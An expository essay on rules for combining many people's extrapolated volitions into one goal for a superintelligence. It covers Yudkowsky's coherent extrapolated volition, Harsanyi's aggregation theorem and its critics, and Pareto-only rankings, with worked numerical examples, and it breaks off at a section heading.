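# Bargaining and veto rules for combining people's extrapolated volitions

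## Extrapolated volition and the problem of combining many people's

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Some moral philosophers had already identified a person's good with what a better-informed version of that person would choose. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) brought the idea into the debate about artificial intelligence by proposing it as the goal for a superintelligence, a machine with far greater abilities than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Because a superintelligence could reshape the world for everyone, he wanted it to act on what everyone would want on reflection rather than on its programmers' opinions.

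People's extrapolated volitions may still differ, so a proposal of this kind needs a rule for turning many people's wishes into one course of action. The most familiar candidate is preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total, counting each person's equally. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to imply that any reasonable rule will be something like this. The main alternatives are to act only on preferences that everybody shares, to look for the option that a fair bargain would produce, or to give each person a veto.

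### One person's volition

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolated volition with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

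Extrapolation is easiest when a person only lacks information. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article from an online reference work that covers AI alignment, also includes changes that come from hearing new arguments and from greater self-knowledge. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation over time. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and sincerely believes the motive is kindness, might drop the cause after seeing how much of that motive was bitterness towards the wearers.

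In a harder example from the 2004 paper, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts other people. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

If this is right, extrapolation removes some conflicts between people before any combining rule is applied. How many is an open question. Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: Coherence versus Extrapolation*, points out that human minds are much more alike in everyday decisions than in large-scale ones. A fundamentalist Christian and a strong Marxist may be equally polite to their neighbours. A superintelligence would have to deal with the large-scale questions, where human minds are least alike.

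### The 2004 proposal for humanity

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence do what people's extrapolated volitions agree on, acting "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". It would model individual minds and work out what each person would want after learning, reflecting and being influenced by others doing the same.

In the paper, coherence rises as more people actively want something and as they want it with stronger emotion or more settled conviction, and it falls as more people actively oppose it. A person's wishes count for less if they are self-contradictory, which Yudkowsky calls muddle, or if nobody could predict what the person would want, which he calls spread. A weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one among 10%.

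Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require a great deal of agreement before steering humanity into a narrow range of futures, but much less to rule out such a range. This leans towards a veto, although he set no threshold and gave no individual the power to block anything.

Two days after the first draft, in the same paper, he moved these rules on coherence out of the core design and made them optional features that extrapolated humanity might adopt. He now thought the system should first find out what procedure humanity would like to live under. A rule requiring compromise would be very hard to abolish if it were already in force, because people would have to compromise on abolishing it.

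What remains in the core protects minorities less. Yudkowsky considers a case in which humanity splits into blocs of 80% and 20%, and the larger bloc votes to disenfranchise the smaller. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the system, because he thinks programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world. As a safeguard, he instead considers a "Last Judge", a person who may inspect the result and switch the machine off but may not change anything.

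He also rejects the suggestion that the machine should start by giving each person control over their own affairs. He argues that a collective procedure can later give power to individuals, but a system that starts with separate individual wishes cannot revise the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

The design does not force people's extrapolated volitions to agree. If they do not cohere on anything, the correct output is that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense. The designers may then try a few other plausible definitions of "want", but they should stop if those fail too.

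### What the later version adds

Yudkowsky restated the proposal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which has additions as late as 2023. He presents CEV as an ideal for people who already know how to make a superintelligence pursue a very complicated goal, and advises against trying it with the first superintelligence. The machine would do what most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, the stock example of what a misdirected AI might manufacture, so the machine should prevent that. It should not intervene on pizza toppings, about which people would still disagree. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on a discussion forum about rationality and AI, includes a similar remark by Yudkowsky that the machine acts on the coherent parts of a volition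 and elsewhere keeps acceptable options open.

Every living person's volition counts equally, but a determined minority can still prevail. The Arbital article gives the example of cruelty to animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be enough to stop it. Yudkowsky borrows this idea from a "parliamentary" model, in which each party uses its limited influence on what it cares about most. He also adds a check by the project's contributors in case the majority turns out to be monstrous.

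He also discusses two people who ask for juice when the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should bring a juice that both would like. If none exists, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who gets the one they like.

It is difficult to get a single rule from these examples. The advice about toppings is to stay out of disagreements, the advice about juice is to act anyway and let chance decide, and the advice about animals is to compare how much people care. These can conflict, as the first two do when leaving a matter alone is itself bad for everyone.

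Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot leave such gaps for the machine to fill. They must decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them, because the machine needs these answers before it can consult anyone. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men, who already had it, voted to extend it to them. A system that later rewrites its own rules has the same problem, since the first rewrite needs a rule too. Yudkowsky concedes this when he says that the programmers choose the starting point. Tomasik (2013), in *CEV: A Utilitarian Critique*, goes further and calls the choice of whom to include arbitrary, adding that there are an astronomical number of ways to extrapolate the volitions of those included.

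### Utilities and gambles

Comparing combining rules exactly requires numbers that represent each person's preferences. A utility function assigns such a number, called a utility, to each outcome. A lottery is a gamble that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and its expected utility is the average of those outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

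Actual people often violate the conditions. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these circular preferences. One remedy Yudkowsky suggests is to ask what the diner would want after learning about the circle. Reflection may not resolve every such case, but the formal arguments and the following example assume that it does.

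A powerful AI affects only three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe. It can leave the status quo S in place, which is how the world would go on without its intervention, or carry out one of three plans. The numbers are utilities representing each person's extrapolated volition.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (status quo) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 9 | 9 | −4 |

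The figures describe attitudes to risk as well as rankings. Ana is indifferent between P for certain and a lottery with an 8/9 chance of R and a 1/9 chance of S. Chloe is indifferent between S for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of Q and a 1/3 chance of R.

A Pareto improvement is a change that is worse for nobody and better for somebody, judged by each person's own preferences. Moving from S to P or Q is a Pareto improvement, but moving from S to R is not, because Chloe loses. An option is undominated, or Pareto-optimal, if no Pareto improvement on it is available. S is therefore dominated, while P, Q and R are all undominated, since any switch between them hurts at least one person.

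The disagreement point is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. In the example it is S for now, but the definition doesn't require it to be the status quo.

### Why the numbers do not simply add up

The zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that preferences over lotteries determine a person's utilities only up to a positive affine transformation. This means that multiplying all of the utilities by the same positive number, and adding the same constant to each, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zeros and different-sized degrees.

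This is harmless for one person's utilities, but it matters when they are added to another person's. Adding a constant to all of Chloe's utilities raises every total equally, so the ranking stays the same, but changing the size of her units can change the ranking. Here are the totals in the original units, then with Chloe's utilities multiplied by ten, then with Ben's divided by ten.

| Units | S | P | Q | R | Highest total |
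|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0 | 10 | 11 | 14 | R |
| Chloe's × 10 | 0 | 19 | 29 | −22 | Q |
| Ben's ÷ 10 | 0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.9 | P |

Each of the three people has the same preferences in every row, but each row has a different winner. Only S can never win, because everyone prefers P and Q to it whatever the units.

A sum therefore needs a further assumption about how much one unit of Ana's utility is worth in units of Ben's or Chloe's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this assumption interpersonal unit comparability and lists the utilitarian sum as a rule it makes possible. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that comparing different people's utilities is meaningless. A more permissive approach treats everyone's most preferred option as equally good for them and everyone's least preferred option as equally bad. If each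 person's scale in the example runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, Q and R tie at 2. But this convention is itself a moral choice, and one objection is that it gives people with expensive tastes more than they should get.

CEV still has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, even though it doesn't mention utilities. Baum observes that letting 10% of people with strong views outweigh 60% with weak ones requires such a comparison. Some convictions make this especially awkward. If one person holds that nobody may ever pollute beyond a certain limit and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, both views may register as infinitely strong, in opposite directions. Capping their strength makes them comparable but misrepresents them.

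Avoiding comparisons between people altogether also has a drawback. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that models that forbid them end up treating all undominated outcomes as equally desirable. In the example, P, Q and R would be equally desirable, so the AI would have no reason to choose one over another. Whether every acceptable rule must compare people in some way is still disputed. According to *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), the claim that social choice needs comparisons of welfare is definitely false on a narrow reading, but the current state of the field supports it on a broader one.

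Suppose the scales are already comparable. The plain sum picks R with 14, against 11 for Q and 10 for P. A majority vote would also pick R, since it is Ana's and Ben's first choice. Chloe ends up at −4, worse off than if the AI had left the world alone, even though two other plans would have benefited all three. The sum counted her extrapolated volition, but Ana's and Ben's gains outweighed her loss. Can a rule take everyone's extrapolated volition into account without summing?

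## Why combining them seems to lead to preference utilitarianism

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi proved that a group must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it is consistent about gambles and follows its members' unanimous preferences. A weighted sum multiplies each person's utility by a fixed positive number, the weight, and adds up the results. Harsanyi was answering economists who let social welfare be almost any function of people's utilities, so long as it rose when theirs did. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, quote his later remark that the theorem's philosophical assumptions are almost trivial, but critics have since disputed nearly all of them.

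### The theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed set of people, a set of outcomes and all the lotteries over those outcomes. It has four premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences between the same lotteries obey it too.
- Everyone, including the group, uses the same probabilities.
- The group follows unanimous preferences. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone and better for somebody, the group prefers it.

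Expected utility theory places four conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and has no circular preferences (transitivity). If the agent ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others never changes which of them the agent prefers (independence).

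Given the premises, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that the group's utility for every lottery is

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people.

The strength of the conclusion depends on which version of the unanimity premise we assume, and Pivato compares three in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, it still maximises a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so the group might count a person's gain as a loss. If it must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight can be negative, though some may be zero. The full premise makes every weight positive. The weights are unique, apart from a common multiplier, if for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a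 preference.

### Why the proof works

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves a simple case with two people sharing out fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utilities run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. One is fond of apples and the other of strawberries.

Consider two ways of using a fair coin. In the joint lottery, either both people get the fruit they are fond of or both get coconuts. In the split lottery, one of them gets the fruit and the other a coconut, and the coin decides which. Each person has a half chance of the fruit in both lotteries, so each is indifferent, and the group must be indifferent too. Since the group goes by expected utility,

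½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(only the apple) + ½U(only the strawberry).

If the group's utility U(neither) is set at 0, U(both) equals U(only the apple) plus U(only the strawberry). When only one person's fruit varies, the group has to rank lotteries as that person does, so its utility is that person's utility times a constant, which is that person's weight.

The premises of this proof force the group to be indifferent between the joint lottery, which always leaves the two people equally well off, and the split lottery, which never does. Someone who values equality might reject that indifference.

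The fruit proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for the other. A geometric argument doesn't need this assumption. It represents each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the people's expected utilities. Because the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is, the group's utility depends only on the point. Mixing two lotteries gives a point on the straight line between theirs, and by expected utility theory the group's utility changes at a constant rate along that line. Points that the group finds equally good must then lie on flat, parallel surfaces, as they do for a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The rest of the unanimity premise ensures that a Pareto improvement always leads to a surface with higher group utility.

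### The argument about CEV

In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, LessWrong contributor AlexMennen applies the theorem to an AI that serves everyone. He replaces Harsanyi's unanimity premise with the harder-to-deny premise that if every person strictly prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B. He also assumes that there is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way.

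These two assumptions imply Harsanyi's premise that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the AI must be too. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. Take two options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Mix a tiny chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B. Everyone now prefers the mixture containing A, so the AI must prefer it too, however tiny the chance. But if the AI preferred B to A, a small enough chance could not reverse that preference. So the AI does not prefer B, and by the same argument it does not prefer A.

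AlexMennen concludes that an AI that maximises anything other than a weighted sum will, in some possible choices, take an option that everyone thinks is worse than another. He directs this especially at people who want to add a separate concern for equality. Mongin and Pivato show how the conflict arises with an example in which a coin decides which of two people gets one amount of utility and which gets the other.

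| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each person | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 9 and 81 | 81 and 9 | 45 | 12 |
| M′ | 25 and 64 | 64 and 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

An AI that maximises the sum of the square roots of people's utilities favours equality, because a square root grows more slowly as utility rises. It picks M′ although both people prefer M. AlexMennen thinks no concern for equality justifies overriding their shared preference, since people's own utilities already include their aversion to the risk of ending up badly off. An egalitarian could reply that the AI, unlike either person, knows that somebody will certainly end up with only 9.

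A commenter on the post objected that a possible failure is not decisive until one knows how likely and how bad it is. In the table, the failure leaves each person half a unit worse off. AlexMennen answered that one could add an instruction to take any option that everyone considers best. This would surely improve the AI, but the AI would no longer obey expected utility theory. Another commenter noticed that the argument assumes the people and their preferences stay fixed, and AlexMennen then added this premise. Otherwise an AI could raise its total by creating, removing or altering people.

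### What the weights can be

Neither Harsanyi's premises nor AlexMennen's determine the weights. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, three sets of positive weights produce three different choices.

| Weights for Ana, Ben and Chloe | S | P | Q | R | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 14 | R |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 6 | Q |
| 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 36 | 30 | 33 | P |

All three satisfy every premise of the theorem. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that other moral considerations might influence the weights. AlexMennen uses the same freedom to deal with the "utility monster", an imaginary being that benefits so much more from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum of utilities would give it everything. Multiplying its utilities by a small number prevents this, but then somebody has to decide how much each person counts, and the theorem doesn't specify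 how.

Giving everyone equal weight requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Applying it requires a way to tell when two people have the same level of well-being.

A separate geometric argument shows that, in a single choice where lotteries between the options are available, every undominated option maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. The lotteries make the set of points the group can reach convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. No reachable point is better for everyone than an undominated option, so a flat surface through that option can separate the reachable points from the points that would be better for everyone. The slope of this surface gives the weights.

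The argument depends on allowing lotteries. Suppose two people can have utilities of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. None of these outcomes dominates another, but 4 and 4 doesn't maximize any weighted sum of their utilities. If they can toss a coin between the two unequal outcomes, each expects 5, so the coin toss dominates 4 and 4.

Some of the weights in this argument can be zero. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, notes that some undominated points do not maximise any weighted sum whose weights are all positive. This can happen where the edge of the region curves, so that one person could gain while another loses almost nothing, and any positive weight on the first person would favour the move. With a finite list of outcomes, as in the example, positive weights always exist.

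One sensible choice therefore cannot show that a rule is not utilitarian, because a utilitarian with suitable weights would have made the same choice. One has to check whether the same weights would also account for the rule's other choices.

### Must people and groups obey expected utility theory?

Harsanyi expected the objection that real people are irrational, so he allowed readers to replace actual preferences with those people would have if they possessed perfect information and were "acting with perfect logic and care". This is close to extrapolated volition, so the premise about individuals suits CEV better than it suits ordinary politics, but it is still an assumption. One commenter on AlexMennen's post noted that a person who refuses to make anyone else worse off may, on reflection, have preferences that violate the theory. Some people may also be unable to compare certain options,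 and a group that leaves those comparisons unresolved needs a different version of the theorem.

The premise about the group is more controversial. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond imagined a benefit that would be worth 1 to either of two people, but that only one of them can have. One plan gives it to the first person, and the other flips a fair coin to decide who gets it. The total is 1 whoever gets the benefit, so the two plans score the same in a sum with equal weights. Diamond thought the group should prefer the coin, because it gives the second person a fair chance.

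This preference violates independence, which implies that if it makes no difference to the group who gets the benefit, mixing the two outcomes should make no difference either. A defender of Diamond must also reject the weaker principle that if one plan is at least as good as another however the coin lands, it is at least as good overall. Mongin and Pivato explain that this principle has the same consequence. When the coin favours the first person, the plans have identical results, and when it favours the second, the results are equally good, so the principle implies that the plans are equally good overall.

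Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for society are not exempt from the standards of rational choice. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, because the example is meant to test whether those standards apply to groups. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" has already decided who each person is. In his view, everyone had an equal chance of being the person the first plan favours, so a second lottery adds no fairness. Later theorists replied that a lottery over who one is and a lottery over what one gets may need to be treated differently. That seems right for CEV in particular, since it has to satisfy people who already know who they are.

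The problem arises even in Yudkowsky's advice to toss a coin when two people want different juices. A weighted sum allows the toss when the two outcomes tie, but it never requires it. A commenter on AlexMennen's post gives an example with higher stakes. One agent gets a utility of 1 if most of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets a utility of 1 if most of it becomes staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off than this has to choose something like an even lottery between the two outcomes rather than guarantee either one. But no agent that obeys expected utility theory can strictly prefer a lottery to every outcome it might produce.

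One solution is to toss the coin first and then build an AI that maximises whichever weighted sum the coin selects. This lets people reach any undominated division of chances while the finished AI still conforms to the theory. The same commenter found this unsatisfying, because the people have already settled the odds between themselves and the AI merely carries out the result. The theorem does not specify how they should settle those odds.

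### When people's beliefs differ

People can agree on a plan because they disagree about the facts. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, uses the example of two gentlemen deciding whether to duel. Each gives himself an 85% chance of winning. Both assign utility 1 to winning and 0 to not fighting, but the first assigns −5 to losing and the second assigns 0. Their expected utilities from the duel are 0.1 and 0.85, so both want to fight. But a group that averaged their utilities and their probabilities would expect −0.75 from the duel and would call it off.

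The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity and proved that the theorem fails in these cases. If two people have different utility functions and different probabilities, but rank at least one pair of plans the same way, no group can obey expected utility theory and also follow all their unanimous preferences.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler tried to repair the theorem by making unanimity binding only for plans that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. The group must then use a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted average of beliefs. Mongin and Pivato found a problem with this version. Suppose two people start with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% for three possible states of the world. One then learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Each now gives a 96% probability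 to the first or third state being true, so both favour a plan that pays off in those two states. If they pooled their information, they would know that the second state is true and that the plan will pay nothing.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, restrict unanimity further, to gambles on events that even people with very different beliefs consider almost equally likely, such as the value of a late digit in the decimal expansion of an unknown quantity. They still derive a weighted sum of utilities, without specifying what the group should believe. Dietrich instead requires the group to update its beliefs properly on new information. He finds that the group must then combine beliefs by a geometric average, but still combine utilities by a weighted sum.

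Differing beliefs are therefore a poor way to avoid summing people's utilities, and for CEV they may hardly arise. AlexMennen suggests that the AI, which would have better probability estimates than anyone, should follow what people would unanimously want if they shared its estimates. This works if fully informed people would agree on the probabilities, which is doubtful if they could still start from different assumptions about what is likely.

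Relaxing unanimity slightly does not achieve much either. Nascimento supposes that when everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group's utility for the first may still be lower than for the second by up to ε. He proves that the group's utility for every lottery is then within ε/2 of a weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights. If the group's utilities run from 0 to 100 and ε is 2, they are never more than 1 away from such a sum. An AI with a slight preference for equality would therefore still be almost a weighted utilitarian. But the proof assumes that the group follows expected utility theory, so it does not address Diamond's objection.

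### Is the weighted sum really utilitarian?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The theorem's utilities describe choices between gambles. Ana's utilities of 8 for P and 9 for R could mean that P satisfies her almost as much as R does, or that R would satisfy her far more but she dislikes risk. Utilitarians want to add up amounts of satisfaction or well-being, and choices between gambles aren't enough to determine these amounts.

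Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how much this matters. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility than one person with 10 and another with none, although total well-being is the same. Summing these utilities gives prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

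Weymark also argued that the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent preferences. If all of a person's utilities are positive, cubing them preserves the person's ranking of lotteries, but a lottery's cubed utility is no longer the average of the cubed utilities of its outcomes. If cubed utilities were used, the group's function would not be a plain sum. Sen accordingly called Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem".

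Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer by starting from utilitarianism. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, measured without reference to gambles. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. By his theorem, the extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of the utilities that represent people's preferences over gambles. If people's situations vary enough, the two sums can rank all riskless outcomes the same way only if each person's well-being and utility differ only in their zero point and unit, which rules out a curved relation such as the square root. Any other group that satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then also maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

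Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that the weights may still be unequal. Their answer also depends on a utilitarian accepting Harsanyi's premises for lotteries. Someone who thinks people may reasonably be cautious with their own well-being has grounds to reject those premises. If utility and well-being match, a gamble with an equal chance of doubling a person's well-being or reducing it to zero is just as good for that person as no gamble, which is hard to believe on any ordinary idea of well-being.

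In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about words. In her view, the early utilitarians never gave well-being a precise scale, so Harsanyi had no definite quantity to confuse with utility. He was entitled to propose the scale that gambles provide and to ask whether utilitarianism is true when well-being is measured that way.

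The objection has less force against preference utilitarianism than against theories about happiness, because the theorem's utilities at least represent preferences. It still applies, though, because a designer who treats the numbers in the example as strengths of preference assumes that people's attitudes to risk measure those strengths. A cautious person may gain or lose influence as a result.

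### Three ways to avoid preference utilitarianism

A rule can avoid preference utilitarianism in three senses, and each supplies a test for the alternatives.

A rule passes the fixed-weights test if no single set of weights reproduces its choices when the available options change but people's preferences stay the same. By Harsanyi's theorem, any rule that passes must break at least one of his premises. For example, a group that strictly prefers Diamond's coin toss passes the test.

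The equal-weights test is easier to pass. A rule passes if its choices differ from those of a plain sum of the utilities it counts, measured on a scale that makes different people's utilities comparable. Any rule that no fixed weights can reproduce passes, but so do a dictatorship and a weighted sum that counts Chloe three times, so passing is not by itself a reason to favor a rule. The test can't be applied without a comparable scale, because tripling Chloe's weight has the same effect as measuring her utilities in units a third of the size.

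To pass the inputs test, a rule must use information other than people's preferences between outcomes. It might depend on what would happen without an agreement or on whose life an outcome concerns, or it might exclude malevolent preferences. A rule that excludes some preferences and adds up the rest equally passes this test but fails the other two.

An AI could pick the plan with the highest plain sum among those that leave nobody below the status quo S. In the example it would reject R and choose Q, as a sum with weights 1, 1 and 3 would. But it would also reject a plan that gave Ana and Ben a million each and left Chloe 0.01 below S. A weight large enough to protect Chloe there would make the AI prefer P to a plan that gave the others 20 each and Chloe 0.9. Under its own rule, the AI would choose that plan over P, because nobody falls below S and the total is higher. No fixed weights fit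 both choices, so the rule passes the fixed-weights test and therefore the equal-weights test. It also passes the inputs test, because its choice depends on which option counts as the status quo.

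## Ranking only what everyone agrees on

The Pareto-only ranking avoids weighing Chloe's loss against Ana's and Ben's gains by ranking two options only when nobody disagrees. One option is better than another if nobody prefers the second and somebody prefers the first. Two options are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. Every other pair stays unranked. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023) defines the rule as the intersection of everyone's rankings, which keeps only the comparisons that all of them contain. The rule needs no disagreement point and ignores the size of people's utilities, so a change in Chloe's units makes no difference.

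In the example, P and Q are better than the status quo S, so an AI that never takes an option when a better one is available rejects S. It has no grounds to choose among P, Q and R, because any switch between them hurts somebody. It may therefore choose R, which leaves Chloe at −4, even though it rejects S, which she prefers to R. Her objection only stops R from counting as better than any other option.

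A variant of Arrow's impossibility theorem gives a formal case for the rule. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn people's rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking, follow unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. With three or more options, every such method makes one person a dictator. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) drops the requirement of completeness. An oligarchy then replaces the dictator. The group ranking follows the oligarchy's members when they agree, and leaves a pair of options unranked when two members have opposite preferences. If the method must also treat everyone alike and satisfy a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the oligarchy is the whole population and the method is the Pareto-only ranking.

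The philosopher Allan Gibbard had studied such oligarchies in a paper written in 1969–70. In *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, Duddy and Piggins (2016) quote his verdict that an oligarchy that includes everyone is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

### How rarely everyone agrees

Suppose n people rank two options independently and at random, without ties. The chance that all of them prefer the first is 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in eight for three people and about one in a trillion for 40.

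With more options there are more pairs on which people might agree. O'Neill, in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981), worked out how many of m options should remain undominated if n people rank them all at random. The expected number is

E = Σ (−1)ⁱ⁺¹ C(m, i) / iⁿ⁻¹, summed from i = 1 to m,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to pick i options out of m. For ten options it gives these values.

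| People | Expected undominated options out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 9.9 |

Forty people who ranked a million options at random would, on average, eliminate about one.

Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016), in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, compared the formula with people's actual preferences in seven areas, including sushi, films, university courses and plans for a party. In every area except a fictional conference with invented speakers, the undominated share grew more slowly than the formula predicts, because real preferences are not random and people share some tastes. Most of the 5,000 people in the sushi data, for instance, liked fatty tuna more than cucumber rolls. But the share still tended to rise with the size of the group, and Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues concede that nearly all options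 may be undominated in a large group.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues also prove that if nobody is ever indifferent, an option that is undominated in a group remains so when more people join, because any option that dominated it in the larger group would also dominate it in the original one. So two people with exactly opposite rankings make every option undominated, whatever the rest of humanity wants. Even on a single question, if each of eight billion people independently had the same small chance of dissenting, that chance would have to be below about one in 11.5 billion for unanimity to be more likely than not.

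Extrapolation would help where people dissent because they are misinformed or haven't thought enough. Nobody has measured how much dissent would remain, and Yudkowsky does not expect it to disappear. In Arbital he calls it unlikely that all humans have the same implicit moral questions, so two people may still expect their extrapolated volitions to conflict. His clearest example of agreement is the wish not to become paperclips, which he ascribes to nearly all humans. CEV can act on a wish that widely shared, but the Pareto-only ranking would leave the matter unranked if even one person sincerely wanted the paperclips.

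Extrapolation could also destroy agreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, argue that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can, so unanimity is less compelling when it rests on incompatible beliefs. They would follow it only if some shared set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. This excludes an ordinary bet, since no single probability lets both sides expect to win money. It doesn't exclude the duel described earlier, in which both men wanted to fight. If they agreed that the first had a 90% chance of winning, their expected utilities would be 0.4 and 0.1, so both would still want to fight. But if the true chance were 50%, the first man would refuse once he knew it, so extrapolation would end their agreement.

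A softer version of the rule would give some weight to near-unanimity. Duddy and Piggins discuss a proportional rule, under which the degree to which it is true that one option is better than another is roughly the share of people who prefer it. If one of three people dissents, this degree falls from 1 to 2/3, whereas the Pareto-only ranking would no longer rank the two options against each other. The proportional rule is close to Yudkowsky's original idea that coherence comes in degrees. But an AI needs a threshold for how high the degree must be before it acts, and a threshold below 1 can produce cycles. If three people rank three options as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X.

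### Why the gaps are not ties

Sen studied the Pareto extension rule, which treats unranked options as equally good. In the example, it would make R exactly as good as both S and P, although P is better than S. Bossert and colleagues note that the rule violates a consistency condition that excludes "money pumps", in which a series of apparently acceptable exchanges leaves someone with a sure loss. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post on LessWrong, concludes more generally that no utility function can represent a ranking in which one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both.

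Ties also differ from gaps in that the slightest improvement to one option breaks a tie, but may not close a gap. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and an extra $1,000 in salary would not settle the question.

Disagreement between people creates the same kind of gap. If the AI finds a way to improve P by 0.1 for everybody, Ana and Ben still prefer R, and Chloe still prefers P. P would rank above R only if Ana and Ben each had a utility of at least 9 under P, which means raising Ben's from 1 to 9. Small improvements to P can't resolve the disagreement, because the AI has to compensate every objector in full.

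### Acting where the ranking gives no answer

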